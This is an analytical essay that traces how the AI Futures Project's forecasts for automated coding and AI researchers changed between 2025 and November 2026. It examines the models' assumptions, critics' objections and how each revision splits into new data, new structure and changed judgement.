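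A hindcast with the same curve does badly too. The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. Run backwards, the accelerating curve takes almost nine years to cover that range. Steady five-month doublings also miss, taking about a year and a half too little. A defender could say that the trend changed in 2024 and that a model of the future only has to match recent data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly that side. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he attributed much of the dispute to how closely calculations must match past data, and thought titotal's standard was too strict in places.

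Other readers had already distrusted the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* describes having set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code, without noticing how strange the curve was. The modellers argued for faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that exponential growth can never reach an infinite time horizon. That argument supports some acceleration at some time, but not the 10% per doubling starting now that the near-term dates depended on.

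Lifland released a corrected version on 8 June 2025, eleven days before titotal published. titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but not most of them. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* also credits the modellers with being open to criticism. In July Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. He cited the corrections and the evidence that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

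Lifland and titotal also disagreed about whether a flawed model should guide decisions. titotal wanted strong conceptual justification, or validation against existing data, before anyone based decisions on a model. Lifland replied, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that people can't avoid such decisions. For example, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to guess, at least implicitly, how soon AI might make the degree worthless. Lifland considered his model the least bad one available. He is right that a decision needs some probability. But when the predicted date results from an assumption about the curve, the simulation adds nothing to that assumption, and a law student would do better to ask how likely it is that the doublings are getting shorter.

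### The model of December 2025

The replacement model, published on December 31, 2025, projects computing power and research staff and calculates effective compute from them, rather than extrapolating time horizons over calendar time. It then passes through three stages.

In the first stage, AI can do a rising share of coding tasks as effective compute grows. The model combines human and AI work into total coding labour, then divides that by what the people could do alone to get the coding uplift. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Both changes make algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and makes the AI better still. In the third stage, this loop runs mostly without people.

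The main milestone became the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The modellers still used time horizons to decide how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs.

This structure can push dates later when growth in effective compute slows, which extrapolating a trend over calendar time can't do. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings of the time horizon away, the time horizon doubles every four months, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each order of magnitude of effective compute then brings three doublings, so the milestone needs 3.3 orders of magnitude and arrives in 3.3 years. If money and chips run short and growth falls to fivefold a year, the same 3.3 orders of magnitude take 4.8 years. Extending the four-month doublings would still give 3.3 years.

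The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Its builders attributed this mainly to smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. Most of the shift therefore came from a change in the model's structure rather than from events in the world. The shift was somewhat larger than the dates suggest, because the new model's milestone, the Automated Coder, is slightly easier to reach than the old model's superhuman coder and should arrive earlier.

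Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which shows their medians moving gradually. The coverage and the reply are both fair, because Lifland's median had always been later than the old model's output. His median for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2033 to 2035 while the new model was being tested. To reduce confusion, the project also replaced Lifland's inputs with Kokotajlo's as the default on its website. This made the date shown on the site earlier, although no one's opinion had changed.

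### Earlier dates in April 2026

Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists four reasons. The project switched to METR's newer task suite, and it added measurements for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

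The first two reasons are new data. The third is mostly data with some reanalysis, and the fourth is judgement, since nobody can observe what time horizon would let a company do without its programmers. A rough calculation shows the combined effect of the last two, assuming Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was 2.4 hours, about a fifth of its 12-hour horizon at 50%. Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) from there takes 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at Kokotajlo's old rate, while reaching one working year takes 9.7 doublings, or 39 months at his new rate.

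| Time horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 62 months | 45 months |
| One working year | 53 months | 39 months |

The calculation leaves out feedback from AI research, so its dates are later than the model's. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of the 23 months between the corners of the table, and the faster doubling accounts for the rest. Between a quarter and two fifths of the shift therefore came from the requirement, which no measurement could correct.

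Kokotajlo said he lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 was impressive. That risks counting the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6's long measured time horizon was already in the data and had moved the forecast date. Lowering the requirement as well is justified only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its time horizon suggested. There was some sign that it was, since Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached a yearly revenue rate of over \$2.5 billion nine months after release. The update also mentions that researchers at AI companies kept predicting early automation, but gives their predictions little weight.

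### Extrapolating the speed-up of coding

By August the project thought time horizons had serious weaknesses as a guide to the Automated Coder. It was unclear which time horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed about whether the trend bends upward, a question titotal had written about earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two methods for setting the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead all gave uplift the most weight.

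The simplest version has three inputs. If $u_0$ is the coding uplift now, $u^*$ the uplift at which companies have an Automated Coder, and $D$ the time in which uplift minus one doubles, the wait is

$$t = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right).$$

The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from mid-August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the other rows.

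| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4 now | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Target of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

All the alternative figures come from the project's own discussion. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as about the lowest plausible figure. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave a figure of 4. The target of 32 is the median in the full AI Futures Model.

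The forecast date depends mostly on today's uplift and very little on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, whereas the different estimates of today's uplift produce dates that span 31 months. People can measure today's uplift, but they still disagree about it. The formula is also most sensitive when the help from AI is smallest. It would give no date if uplift were exactly 1, and the 2025 trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI would have put uplift below 1.

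The doubling time rests on thinner evidence. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in use at the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first was a median among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean. Staff probably also overstate how much AI helps them. If they overstate the excess by the same factor each time, the doubling time is unaffected, but the starting point is still too high. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift grew more slowly.

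A reader of the August update asked how any percentage speed-up could justify dismissing every programmer. If AI did 95% of the coding work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take a twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20, but it would stop if the people left. An uplift of 20 therefore isn't enough to show that AI has reached the milestone.

The full model deals with this through its automation curve, which rises towards a ceiling slightly above 100% of coding tasks, so that AI eventually does them all. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. The answer to the reader's question depends on whether the last few tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones, and staff surveys of uplift don't measure this.

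The update moved the dates only slightly earlier. It also corrected an approximation in the code that treated present progress as if AI contributed nothing to it, which had made some forecasts too early. A second change slowed the stage after the Automated Coder by accounting for the time developers need to retrain a model before they can benefit from better algorithms.

### The condition added in August

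The August update also changed what the forecasts assumed about the pace of development. Until then, the project's documentation implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention. The forecasters had hardly thought about such delays, and some had assumed the dates did not allow for them. They decided to make their forecasts from then on conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, and edited the documentation to match.

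A conditional forecast can give a much earlier date than an unconditional one. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability by mid-2028 if nobody slows development, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. The unconditional probability is then 35%. A reader planning a career would need the unconditional figure, but the project no longer tries to supply it because it considers the conditional one more informative. That is reasonable for a group that models AI research and has no special knowledge of governments, but it makes the earlier medians hard to compare with the later ones, because nobody can now tell which of them were conditional.

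### Agreement among three methods

In August the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo wrote that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, so he was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident.

The three methods differ only in how they set the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder appears. The same forecasting model then estimates when developers will reach that level, using one set of projections for chips, staff and algorithms, so an error in those projections moves all three dates together. The methods' data also overlap, since a strong new AI model raises time horizons, revenue and reported uplift at once.

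Averaging the three methods reduces error much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 18 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would have a typical error of about 10 months. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, it would be about 16 months.

Each method also needs a number that has to be chosen by judgement, and the same three people chose all of them. For revenue, for example, the project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and it put growth in the index at 15 points a year. Together these imply tenfold revenue growth a year, which Anthropic had achieved for several years. The forecasters entered five- to sevenfold instead because they expected a slowdown. A hundredfold rise in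 revenue takes 2.6 years at sixfold growth and two years at tenfold. The lower rate may well be right, but the two results are seven months apart, and an expectation about the answer could influence which rate the forecasters choose.

The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been biased in this way. They said they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but that Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Avoiding the results offers limited protection anyway, because people who have worked with such models for years can guess roughly what a five-month doubling time will give.

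Lifland and Halstead both adjusted the model's forecasts despite the agreement. Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### The surprise of November 2026

The next update came less than three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the rough doubling in the pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast.

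Even the most aggressive of the three versions of the August model, the one with Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%.

The headline milestone changed again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was around the end of 2028 and Lifland's was about 2030. In November, all the forecasters thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

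They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
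| Exponential growth of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first row deserves the most caution. The forecasters kept their equations and input distributions but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's new figure, which left fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's. The remaining simulations are a good guide if the equations are right and he was unlucky with the inputs. But if the equations are wrong, those simulations match the figure for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. The forecasters' check suggests this is partly the case. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, so the simulations that passed the first filter had tended to show speed-ups growing too steeply. The forecasters tried to explain why the model failed but reached no strong conclusions.

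METR's figure is uncertain, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

The cause of the acceleration is also open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning arrived, and that Anthropic's had a similar one-time jump in late 2025 for the same reason. nostalgebraist added that few people credited OpenAI's jump to AI programmers, which weren't good enough at the time. If this is right, the AI-driven speed-up is well below 1.7 and the filter selected the wrong simulations.

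Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy about what people inferred from them. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. He also points out that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. Most people who expect a long wait accept that AI may come to do AI research well, but doubt that this leads quickly to AI that outperforms experts in every field, since the data may be hard to collect. The report therefore gives them no reason to change their minds. This objection is weaker against the 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher than against the 35% to 65% for what follows it.

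### The revisions sorted by cause

The table assigns each shift to its causes. "Top-expert AI" is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Revision | Shift in date | New data | New structure | Changed judgement | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's top-expert AI: 2031 to 2033 | AI tools slowed programmers in a trial | Corrections to the model | – | – |
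| December 2025 | Model's date for full coding automation: 3 to 5 years later | – | Effective compute with feedback from research | Smaller early speed-ups | Superhuman coder became Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland early 2032 to mid-2030 | New METR suite, three new AI models | – | Required time horizon cut from three years to one; part of the faster doubling | – |
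| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Staff surveys, revenue | Uplift and revenue methods, retraining time | Weights for the three methods | Conditional on no slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo about end of 2028 to 2027, Lifland about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Filtered simulations and simple extrapolations | Trust in METR's 80% | Headline milestone became Superhuman AI Researcher |

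New data was the main cause of revision only in November and perhaps in April. The largest move in the other direction, in December 2025, came from rewriting the model. If a forecaster changes a date by three to five years without learning much about the world, the model's structure was already that uncertain, and the earlier version's error bars should have been at least that wide.

In April 2025 the old model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2028, and Lifland adjusted this to 2030 in his own forecast. In August 2026 he judged that his later date now looked more accurate, and he took this as a reason to add time again. By November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. None of these forecasts has resolved, but if that one is right, the flawed model's date was already too late and Lifland's adjustment moved it in the wrong direction.

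### Whether frequent revision makes the model testable

Frequent updates can make a forecast easier to test. The August version gave probabilities for the state of AI research in November, anyone could rerun it with their own inputs, and it failed within three months. The project found the failure itself by checking what probability its old model had given the new observation. An unrevised forecast from 2025 would probably have been too vague about late 2026 to fail so clearly. By the standard rule for comparing models, the 1.7 speed-up would have favored a rival that gave it a 20% probability over Kokotajlo's version by at least a factor of five, though nobody seems to have published such a rival in advance.

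The same habit can also make a model harder to prove wrong. None of the medians in the table has resolved, and the project had replaced nearly all of them within about six months. It gave a reason for each replacement, but the milestone changed twice and the condition once, so a critic in 2028 will have to choose which version, forecaster and question to grade. The condition is also open to dispute. If a company stops training for two months because of a safety scare, the forecast's critics and defenders will disagree about whether development still went as fast as technically feasible.

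The AI Futures Project publishes its inputs and says that it will move its dates in both directions, which it has done. The medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* noted that by April they lay between the first forecasts and those of late 2025. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty, an author replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily widen if progress disappoints, because the remaining probability would then spread over more distant years.

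The three moves in 2026 all went in the same direction, and the last was by far the largest. That would be acceptable under the martingale test if November's evidence had been unforeseeable. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that it was foreseeable. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He considers the forecasters' new dates a correction of an earlier failure to update, and he still puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The project might answer that companies have reasons to exaggerate and that METR's investigation was the first from outside. That is a fair reason to have waited, but giving less than 4% to a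 speed-up of 1.7 meant discounting the companies' statements very heavily.

The November forecast will be easier to prove wrong than the earlier ones, because most of its probability for the Superhuman AI Researcher falls within about 13 months. Lifland and colleagues published it in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In the same post, they urged an industry-wide pause. The forecast is conditional on no such pause, so it will never resolve if governments or companies take that advice.
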